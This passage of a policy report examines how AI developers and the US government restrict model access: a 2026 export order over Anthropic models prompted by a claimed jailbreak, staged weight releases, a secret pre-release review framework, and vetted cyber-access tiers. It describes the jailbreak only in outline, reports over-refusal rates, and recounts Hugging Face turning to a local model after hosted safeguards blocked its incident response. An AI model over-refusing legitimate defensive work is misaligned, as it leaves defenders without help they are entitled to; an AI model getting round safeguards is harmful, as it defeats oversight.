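David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

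Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Before the launch, outside testers and government bodies had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

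Outsiders gave Anthropic some support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. But the public has not seen all the government's evidence, and a demonstration on minor flaws does not prove that the same method would fail on serious ones.

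Anthropic then trained a program that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The fix doesn't show whether the original flaw was serious or trivial, since either kind can be easy to fix.

Even if the government was right about the danger, a jailbreak is an odd reason for a rule about nationality. The technique works the same way for an American criminal as for a Russian spy, so the danger would justify repairing the model or withdrawing it from everyone. A reported worry about China fits the letter better. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a separate report, from a single source, that a group linked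 to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in government raised that issue with it. If officials believed it, they had a much better reason to restrict Mythos abroad, but that would not explain why an American company's Canadian staff lost Fable 5.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter required a licence for "export" of the models, although Anthropic had no plan to send the weights anywhere. Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what crossed the border when someone in Paris typed a question and received an answer. The weights, the answers and the use of the model raise separate questions.

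Weights are the easiest case for export controls. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and sending them abroad would look much like sending a secret blueprint. Showing them to a foreign employee in California would probably be a deemed export. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mostly affect the company's foreign staff, including some it might need to fix a jailbreak.

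The government could instead treat some of the model's answers as technology. The rules already control certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer containing information necessary to develop such an item might need a licence. A working attack program might then need one, while a translated menu would not. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably reach such answers. According to the Harvard essay, however, Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory, because it named the models without identifying dangerous kinds of answer or the controlled items they might help someone build. A ban on all use would also cover millions of harmless answers. Rozenshtein says the government would have to justify that as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones.

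The government's hardest task is to show that use alone counts as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a foreigner who uses software over the internet does not receive an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees even less of the underlying technology, because the model's weights and code stay on Anthropic's servers.

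The government's best reply is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and others of distilling its models. If a developer can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, perhaps giving access to the model also gives away the technology.

The Harvard essay answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people can barely follow. A skilled engineer can work backwards, slowly and with difficulty, from object code to something like the source code, but the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code. The essay argues that there is little reason to give the risk of distillation more weight than the risk of reverse engineering.

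The comparison is persuasive, but it comes from the rule on deemed exports, so it helps foreigners inside the United States, while users abroad have to rely mainly on the older cloud opinions. A court might also decide that distillation is easier than reverse engineering, because a laboratory can automate its questions. That would support limits on customers who send millions of questions, but not a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks ten a day.

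The Commerce Department also relied on its power to impose temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether it had followed the consultation and public notice that this power requires (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Sanctions law may offer another route, since the Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But it protects the flow of "informational materials", which might well include a chatbot's answers.

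Congress could settle part of the question. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown, which sees it as evidence that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That is reasonable but not proof, since Congress sometimes spells out a power that an agency already has. The bill would apply only to remote use of items that the export rules cover, so someone would still have to decide which models the rules cover.

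On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. Legion claimed that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the judge never ruled on the claim and the government's theory remains untested. The government's theory looks strong for weights, arguable for certain answers and weak for ordinary use.

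### Any dangerous ability, or only a new one?

Even with clear legal authority, a government would need to decide which models to control. Hoefer describes two approaches. Officials could control any model with a sensitive ability, such as finding flaws in software, or only models that let an adversary do something it couldn't do with other available models. The second approach applies the idea of marginal risk to export law.

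Anthropic's defence depended on the second approach. It argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find the flaws found through the jailbreak, so cutting off Fable 5 kept very little from a hostile state. The House members asked the Commerce Department whether the ability that worried it was unique to Anthropic's models, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard.

Controlling only new abilities would keep export controls rare and prevent companies from losing customers needlessly. It would also require officials to know what every other serious model in the world can do, including Chinese ones, and update that knowledge every few weeks. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the expertise and suspects they will drift towards the broader approach because it is easier to run.

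There is also a serious argument for the broader approach. If officials wait until they are sure that an ability is new and dangerous, it may already have spread. This argument is much stronger for weights than for hosted access, which a company can switch off the same evening, as Anthropic did. Delay can make controls on published weights useless, yet the AI Diffusion Rule exempted those weights.

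The broader approach would also cover almost every leading model, because nearly all of them have some military or intelligence use. A government would have to license the whole industry or choose which companies to pursue. In June the government chose one company, and Rozenshtein noted reports that it had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

Controlling new abilities seems the better approach for hosted models, with a short-term emergency power for cases where officials have not had time to check whether a model's abilities are new. The controls should expire once a comparable model is freely available, because after that they mostly penalize the company that was first.

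### A secret letter or a public rule

Many critics accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model but object to how it acted in June. Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that people should be able to find out what the law is and adjust their behaviour before the government enforces it, and that officials should have clear authority and treat similar cases alike. The June order did poorly on each count. The public learned of it from Anthropic, few people expected export law to apply, and nobody announced a standard by which OpenAI or Google could tell whether their models were next.

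The secrecy also made it harder to rule out a personal motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. This doesn't show that the order was a punishment, but a published standard applied to every developer would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

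Five senators raised the commercial cost in an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They wrote that if customers cannot predict when Washington will suspend an American model, they will plan around that risk, and some will choose Chinese models instead. The senators also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability too dangerous to release, and how a company could appeal. Companies had no way to appeal at the time. Spencer Fane found neither criteria for reimposing the controls nor a right to a hearing in the letter that lifted them.

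Kessler defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said BIS had relied on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Applications for an export licence go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need the same process. He expected more rules on releasing advanced models, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said officials had dealt with the problem quickly, in two weeks.

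Speed and some secrecy are defensible at the start of an emergency. Announcing the details of a serious jailbreak would help attackers find it, and months of public consultation would leave the model exposed. But the government could keep the technique secret and still publish the test it applies, the evidence a company must provide and the order's expiry date. Publishing these would not have revealed how to get round Fable 5's safeguards.

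Kessler also warned that BIS can restrict a model if its developer stays outside the new voluntary scheme, according to S&P Global. This may get more developers to show their models to the government early, but it makes the scheme much less voluntary. It also gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with whoever is Commerce Secretary.

The United States could fix much of this without a new kind of law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models before release, and Hoefer would add a published standard for which results lead to which restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical limits for worrying models under a temporary classification, 0Y521. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, and would have more than 90 minutes to work out which of their users were foreign.

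## The case for deciding by time: staged access and delayed weights

A developer that worries about a model can give it to some people now and to everyone else later, without excluding any country. A nurse in Toronto and a nurse in Ohio would end up with the same access. Supporters think a new model is most dangerous in its first weeks, before anyone has tested it thoroughly or repaired the software it can break into. Waiting also leaves the developer free to change its plans.

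### Four reasons to wait

How long a delay should last depends on its purpose. Developers and governments have at least four.

| Purpose of the delay | What would count as success | When the delay should end |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Testers find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, and the developer fixes them or changes its plans | When the testers have finished and the fixes work |
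| Letting defenders repair weaknesses | People install the repairs before attackers get a comparable model | When the most important repairs are in place, or when attackers have a comparable model anyway |
| Letting a government examine the model | Officials learn something they can act on and give the developer a reasoned decision | On a deadline, unless officials have legal grounds for a restriction |
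| Keeping a commercial lead | The company earns more money | Whenever the company likes, since safety doesn't depend on it |

A single delay can serve several of these purposes, and outsiders often can't tell which one matters most to the company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that keeping a model closed protects a developer's subscription revenue and its hold on customers, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. A company may therefore withhold a model for longer than the public interest requires. It may also publish a model too early, for example to undercut a competitor's product, if the harm from any misuse will fall on other people.

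One way to check a company's stated reason for a delay is to ask what would make it end the delay early. Suppose Heron's developer says it is withholding the weights until October so that forty organisations can repair their software. If they all finish in May and the date doesn't move, the developer must have another reason for the remaining five months.

### GPT-2 and its 264 days

OpenAI carried out the best-known staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible passages of English. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. On 14 February it announced the model but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

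OpenAI and its outside partners used the time to study the smaller versions. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, though it thought detection would need support from other methods. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but warned that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

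The delay worked fairly well as a period of testing, because each stage gave OpenAI evidence for deciding on the next. It is much harder to judge whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI also lost control of the timetable in August 2019, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. For roughly the last ten weeks of the delay, people could already download a rough equivalent of the model OpenAI was withholding.

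### How long developers wait now

Some developers of open-weight models don't wait at all, and others wait about two weeks.

| Model | Announcement or first access | Weights | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Same day | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Same day | None |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Same day | None |
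| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

These models are too few to show what is typical, as Commey warns about a similar list. The intervals also cover different kinds of waiting. The public couldn't use the full GPT-2 at all until November 2019, whereas anyone could use both Kimi models on Moonshot's servers from the first day.

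Eleven or twelve days of hosted access may be enough for a developer to see how people try to misuse a model and to correct an obvious mistake. But that is far too little time for defenders to repair much software, and attackers can use the hosted model in the meantime. Moonshot may also be waiting partly for commercial reasons, since no other company can sell access to the model until the weights come out.

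A model's publication date can also make it seem more available than it is. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on at least 64 specialised AI chips. A national laboratory might have it working within days of downloading it, but a small hospital would probably have to wait for another company to host it or for someone to make a smaller version.

Moonshot and Z.ai each set a date for a particular model. A standing promise to publish every model once it reaches a certain age would go much further, because people could plan around models that don't exist yet. Elon Musk came close to making one in February 2025, when he said his company xAI would generally publish the previous version of its Grok model once the next was fully out. xAI published Grok 2's weights that August, about six months after launching Grok 3. But Musk set no fixed date, and xAI could decide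 when a new version was "fully out".

### Mythos Preview: defenders first

Anthropic used a delay mainly to help defenders when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It therefore wanted the people who maintain important software to find and repair its flaws first.

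Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave eleven launch partners access to the model. They included technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software and could not afford to scan it without the credits.

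Anthropic reported that after a month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and together more than ten thousand. This is good evidence that the partners used their head start. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and people install it, and fixing ten thousand flaws takes a lot of work. Anthropic withheld most of the details and promised to publish much more once the fixes were in wide use, so the release of information depended on a condition instead of a date.

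On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations if they met its security requirements. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. It still reserved Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, for selected defenders, and set no date for giving others access to the riskiest abilities.

### Thirty days for the government

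On the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed an order that gave the government early access to new models. An earlier draft would have given officials access for 90 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump had been due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House postponed it after technology executives objected and the president and his advisers had doubts. The final version cut the period to 30 days.

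*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order also directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate.

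The 30 days cover only the time before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how much longer the public must wait. If Heron's developer gave the model to the government on 30 January, forty partners could have it on 1 March and the public on 1 April, two months after the government received it.

If the best open-weight models are about three months behind, as Raschka estimates, a 30-day review also uses up a third of a closed developer's lead. But 30 days may be too short to find every danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the scheme's possible gaps, along with developers declining to take part. It also warns that government systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract hackers.

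### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

The scheme affected OpenAI before officials had finished designing it. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department had blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners and gave the government their names. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", in the words of an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

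The hold-up lasted about two weeks, roughly as long as Moonshot's delays, but outsiders can't say what it achieved or whether officials found anything important in GPT-5.6. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that officials never defined when the review began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when time ran out. She also cites a report that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

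### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August but refused to publish it. Trump's order had classified the hacking test but not the framework. A White House official told reporters that the framework being unclassified did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

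Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on a White House meeting with companies on 4 August, who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). They said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would run the review. During it, the model would stay in a highly secure environment, with detailed records of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Limiting their access could slow the company's research, because AI companies use their unreleased models for that work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials wanted to review models as close to launch as possible, so a developer would have little time to fix any problems the officials found.

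The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is odd for a policy based on delay, since an open-weight release is the only kind that nobody can reverse. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that a scheme built on cooperation with developers "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That explains why the framework omits models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, but not why it omits those from Amazon, which also publishes open weights and could easily cooperate. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

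American developers of open models aren't sure whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a month's delay, but Nolan found that some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) also reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller companies have to guess at rules that large companies in the preview can plan their next launch around.

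Attempts to get the document released have mostly failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it, and in September the government handed over 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the White House had declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the group. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent, so this makes it harder to trust that its technical findings, rather than politics, will decide how long a model waits.

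### Is it a licence?

Critics on the left and right say the government now licenses AI models in all but name. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps add up to one. The government made an example of Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited launch that it plainly didn't want. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation came to the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and complained that even the administration didn't know what a company must do to win approval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Lee saw GPT-5.6 as the sign that Anthropic was not a special case.

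The government can answer that the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing". A president would need some basis in existing law to impose such a system, and Just Security expected courts to block an attempt without one. OpenAI could formally have refused, but Anthropic had just lost its two best models with 90 minutes' notice, and Kessler later warned that his bureau could restrict models from developers who stayed outside the scheme. The critics are right that companies facing that threat effectively needed permission in June and July. But their two main examples predate the framework, and its secrecy makes it hard to know whether officials have behaved differently since.

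In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for Lawfare in October, Conner asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests leading American models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If the framework kept such bodies out during the review, a delay meant to apply to everyone would become another way of favouring one country.

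There is still a good case for the review itself. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a reason to think it is ready, so someone else should check whether it is. Governments know about threats that developers don't, and they can warn a power company or repair their own systems before a launch. De Mooy, one of the scheme's sharper critics, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle and notes that governments have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order provides the framework for a workable system and regrets that Trump did not make it mandatory.

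The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers a lighter version. A few weeks before releasing a model with materially new abilities, developers would voluntarily show it to the Commerce Department's testing centre, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2024. Officials would use the time to prepare but would have no new power to stop the launch. This would achieve most of the purpose of a review, but it would fail in the rare case where officials found something alarming and the company released the model anyway. For that reason, some critics of the present scheme, including Conner, want Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with courts able to review its use.

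### A date or a condition?

A fixed date is a simple way to end a delay, and people can plan for it. Software companies already work with such dates. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline makes the maker hurry and prevents it from repeatedly asking for more time. De Mooy would similarly set a maximum length for government reviews and let the developer release the model when time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

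But the right length is hard to guess in advance. Project Zero's deadline usually concerns one flaw and one company, while Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in dozens of companies' software within a month. Commey would tie a defender-first release to results, such as tested repairs, protected systems and help for organisations that could not manage alone, so the release date would depend on how quickly repairs were made. Commey also lists events that should make a developer reconsider its decision, including a new open-weight model from abroad or a large fall in the cost of running one.

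Conditions can be abused, however, and a developer that promises to publish "when it is safe" can easily end up never publishing. The developer usually judges whether it has met the conditions, and it may be making money while it waits. Some conditions are also impossible to meet in full, since there will always be a clinic that runs ten-year-old software and has nobody to update it.

The better choice depends on whether anyone can undo the release. A fixed date with release by default makes sense for hosted access, and for government reviews of hosted models, because the provider can still withdraw the model. An automatic date is too risky for weights, which cannot be recalled. The developer should instead set conditions and a date on which it must publish the evidence on each condition and say what it will do next. If three of Heron's forty organisations had not repaired their software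 by 1 October, its developer could withhold the weights, but it would have to explain what those three still had to fix, why the danger justified making everyone else wait, and when it would decide again.

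## The case for deciding by user and use

Country and date are rough guides to what someone will do with a model. Some people would rather consider the user, the tools the model can access and where it runs. On this view, a developer should let a hospital's security team in Jakarta use more of Heron's abilities than an anonymous account in Chicago.

Suppose one in 10,000 users would misuse Heron in one country, and three in 10,000 in another. Barring the second country would shut out 9,997 harmless users for every three attackers, and leave every attacker in the first country with access. Checking each person who asks for the riskiest functions could stop attackers in both countries. A user's country still matters when the danger is a foreign government, but few of the people affected by a national ban work for an army or a spy agency.

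### One model in three settings

Suppose Heron's developer offers it to the public as a chatbot. A software company runs the same model as an agent that can browse the internet, run commands and carry out long tasks by itself. A hospital gets its own copy under a contract and runs it on a server with no outside connection. Its staff use the model to summarise patients' records and look for flaws in the hospital's software.

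| Setting | Likely serious harms | Safeguards that help most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | A user gets working attack code, or acts on a false answer | Filters, refusals, monitoring, account bans | The developer can't see what users do with the answers |
| Agent with internet access | The model itself breaks into a system, deletes files or sends out private data | Limits on what it can reach, human approval of risky actions, an isolated workspace | Each step may look harmless |
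| Offline copy in a hospital | A summary gives the wrong dose; an employee misuses records; someone steals the copy | Checks by doctors, the hospital's own permissions and logs, the missing connection | The developer can't monitor the copy or switch it off |

The chatbot only produces text, so an attacker still has to run the code, and the developer has a chance to notice the request first. The agent can run the code itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* ranks autonomy from 0 to 4. It gives 0 to a system that only answers prompts, 3 to one that works for long periods with authority over outside systems, and 4 to one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Heron is therefore at 0 as a chatbot and at 3 as an agent, even though its weights are the same.

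Refusals do less to control an agent, because it can cause damage by misunderstanding an innocent request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends keeping security agents away from the open internet and sensitive live systems, reviewing risky actions before they happen, and specifying which systems an agent may access.

The hospital's copy can't attack anyone outside while the server stays disconnected. A wrong dose is the bigger worry, and a doctor who checks the summary against the patient's chart is a better safeguard against that than a filter on hacking requests. Running its own copy also lets the hospital keep its records from the developer. But the risk is low only while the copy stays on that server. An employee who steals it can connect it to the internet and train away its refusals. A developer can trust a few well-protected organisations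 with copies because of where and how they run them, but it can't know how people will run the model once it publishes the weights.

### How trusted access works

For hosted models, developers put this idea into practice through trusted access. They check who a user is and what work they do, then let approved users give the model tasks that the public version refuses.

Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Firms must give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work, and for the lowest tier, Defense Access, the program relies mostly on that description to check their purpose. A firm that wants the Red Team tier, which covers writing attack code, needs stronger evidence, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw.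 It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use.

Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved user gets no extra help with biological viruses. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every tier. It normally keeps records of approved users' activity to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

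OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, works in a similar way. Individuals need a physical security key, which makes a vetted person's account harder to steal, and OpenAI can withdraw approval from anyone who no longer has one. Vetting can also exclude honest users. OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of a technical error in its verification process, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

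The tiers differ widely in what they allow. In August 2026 OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent, and 2.0 per cent for users in Blue, Daybreak's lower tier. In the higher tier, Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 per cent.

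OpenAI designed this test around the riskiest work. Despite the 2.0 per cent, Blue is useful for more ordinary tasks, such as investigating a break-in, because it removes filters that block them. The gap comes mostly from OpenAI changing which requests the model refuses, rather than from a difference in skill. Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on one of OpenAI's tests of finding flaws and on the standard version of a difficult test of exploiting them. OpenAI then chose who could use the version that refuses less.

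Commey offers a way to weigh the costs of refusals. The formula concerns safeguards on downloadable models, but the trade-off is much the same for hosted ones. Let m be the harm from casual misuse without a safeguard, and δ the share of it that the safeguard prevents. Let d be the value of the protection defenders could get from the model, and f the share they lose because the safeguard gets in their way. Leaving other effects aside, the safeguard is worth having if:

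δm > fd

Suppose a safeguard prevents 60 per cent of harm worth 10, which saves 6. If it also deprives defenders of 10 per cent of protection worth 40, they lose 4, so the developer should keep it. If they lose 20 per cent, the loss is 8 and the safeguard does more harm than good. Trusted access is meant to reduce f, the share of protection lost, for people with a good reason to ask, while keeping δ, the share of harm prevented, high for everyone else.

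### Who the programmes admit

GPT-5.5-Cyber is now closed to new users, and OpenAI will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027. New applicants to Daybreak Red get GPT-5.6-Cyber, while access to the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. OpenAI runs another programme for public institutions, which by May 2026 had admitted the United States and Canada, followed by South Korea and Japan, according to DigitalToday.

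GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for biology and drug research. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks that applicants have legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, approved organisations join one of two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for work at the frontier of biology and includes a stronger model.

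When GPT-Rosalind launched in April 2026, only vetted business customers in the United States could use it, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind*. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in June.

| Programme | Who may apply | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Some regions excluded, but not named |
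| Daybreak Red | Organisations; individuals only by exception | Some regions excluded, but not named |
| OpenAI's government programme | Public institutions | United States, Canada, South Korea and Japan by May 2026 |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | None named in the programme's rules |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | None named in the programme's rules |
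| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, for up to 25 users | None named, but Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a business contract | Worldwide, if eligible |
| GPT-Rosalind's academic plan | University laboratories | United States only |

Programmes meant to grant access by user still depend partly on country. A biologist at a university in Ohio can apply through the academic plan, while one in Nairobi needs an employer with a business contract. A foreign power company that wants Anthropic's top tier has to satisfy American officials, although Anthropic says most such companies don't need that tier.

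Some of this may be practical. A developer can vet people only where it can check their documents, and OpenAI cites its identity-verification requirements as a reason it can't approve people in some places. That is a better reason than nationality for refusing someone, though the effect on the person refused is the same. Developers can also widen a programme over time. Anthropic's separate scheme for Mythos Preview was expanding to more than 15 countries by June, according to Business Today (2026).

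### When the safeguards blocked the defenders

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in by an AI agent. Its security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through, and first sent the records to leading models through commercial APIs, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.

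The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The team says it took hours, rather than the usual days, to reconstruct the attack and work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. None of that sensitive material left the company.

This was not a controlled comparison. Hugging Face did not name the hosted models or report testing them on the same records with the safeguards off. Without the safeguards, they might have done the work better or worse than GLM-5.2. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models.

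The incident is still good evidence that a safeguard can fail defenders when they most need help. In Commey's formula, f may be small on average but close to 1 during an attack. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, concluded that American developers should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers.

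Trusted access might have helped Hugging Face if the company had already been approved. OpenAI brought it into its programme only after the intrusion, according to The Record. Even for its quickest tier, Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and this intruder spread through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Providers could fix part of this with an emergency route for organisations under attack, though attackers would try to use it too.

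### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer that lets people download a model can still restrict its use through the licence. BigScience, an international research project, did this with its language model BLOOM in 2022. The licence forbade several uses, including interpreting medical results, and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, among other things.

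If someone breaks such a licence, the developer can end it and demand that they delete their copies. The developer can also ask websites to remove altered versions and cloud companies to stop hosting them, or sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright, which may allow a court to order the person to stop.

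Licence terms are harder to enforce when they cover model weights. It isn't settled whether copyright protects weights, because a computer produced them during training. A developer that gave the model away may also struggle to prove that a breach cost it money. Before it can sue, it has to learn of the breach, usually from a journalist or a victim, then identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them.

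Such licences can also restrain the wrong people. A hospital with lawyers would have obeyed BLOOM's ban on interpreting medical results, even if doctors checked every answer, while a fraudster could ignore all the licence's restrictions. The developer can also change which users it exempts. In November 2024 Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama for national security, so permission for military use came to depend partly on the user's country.

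### Who is responsible under EU law

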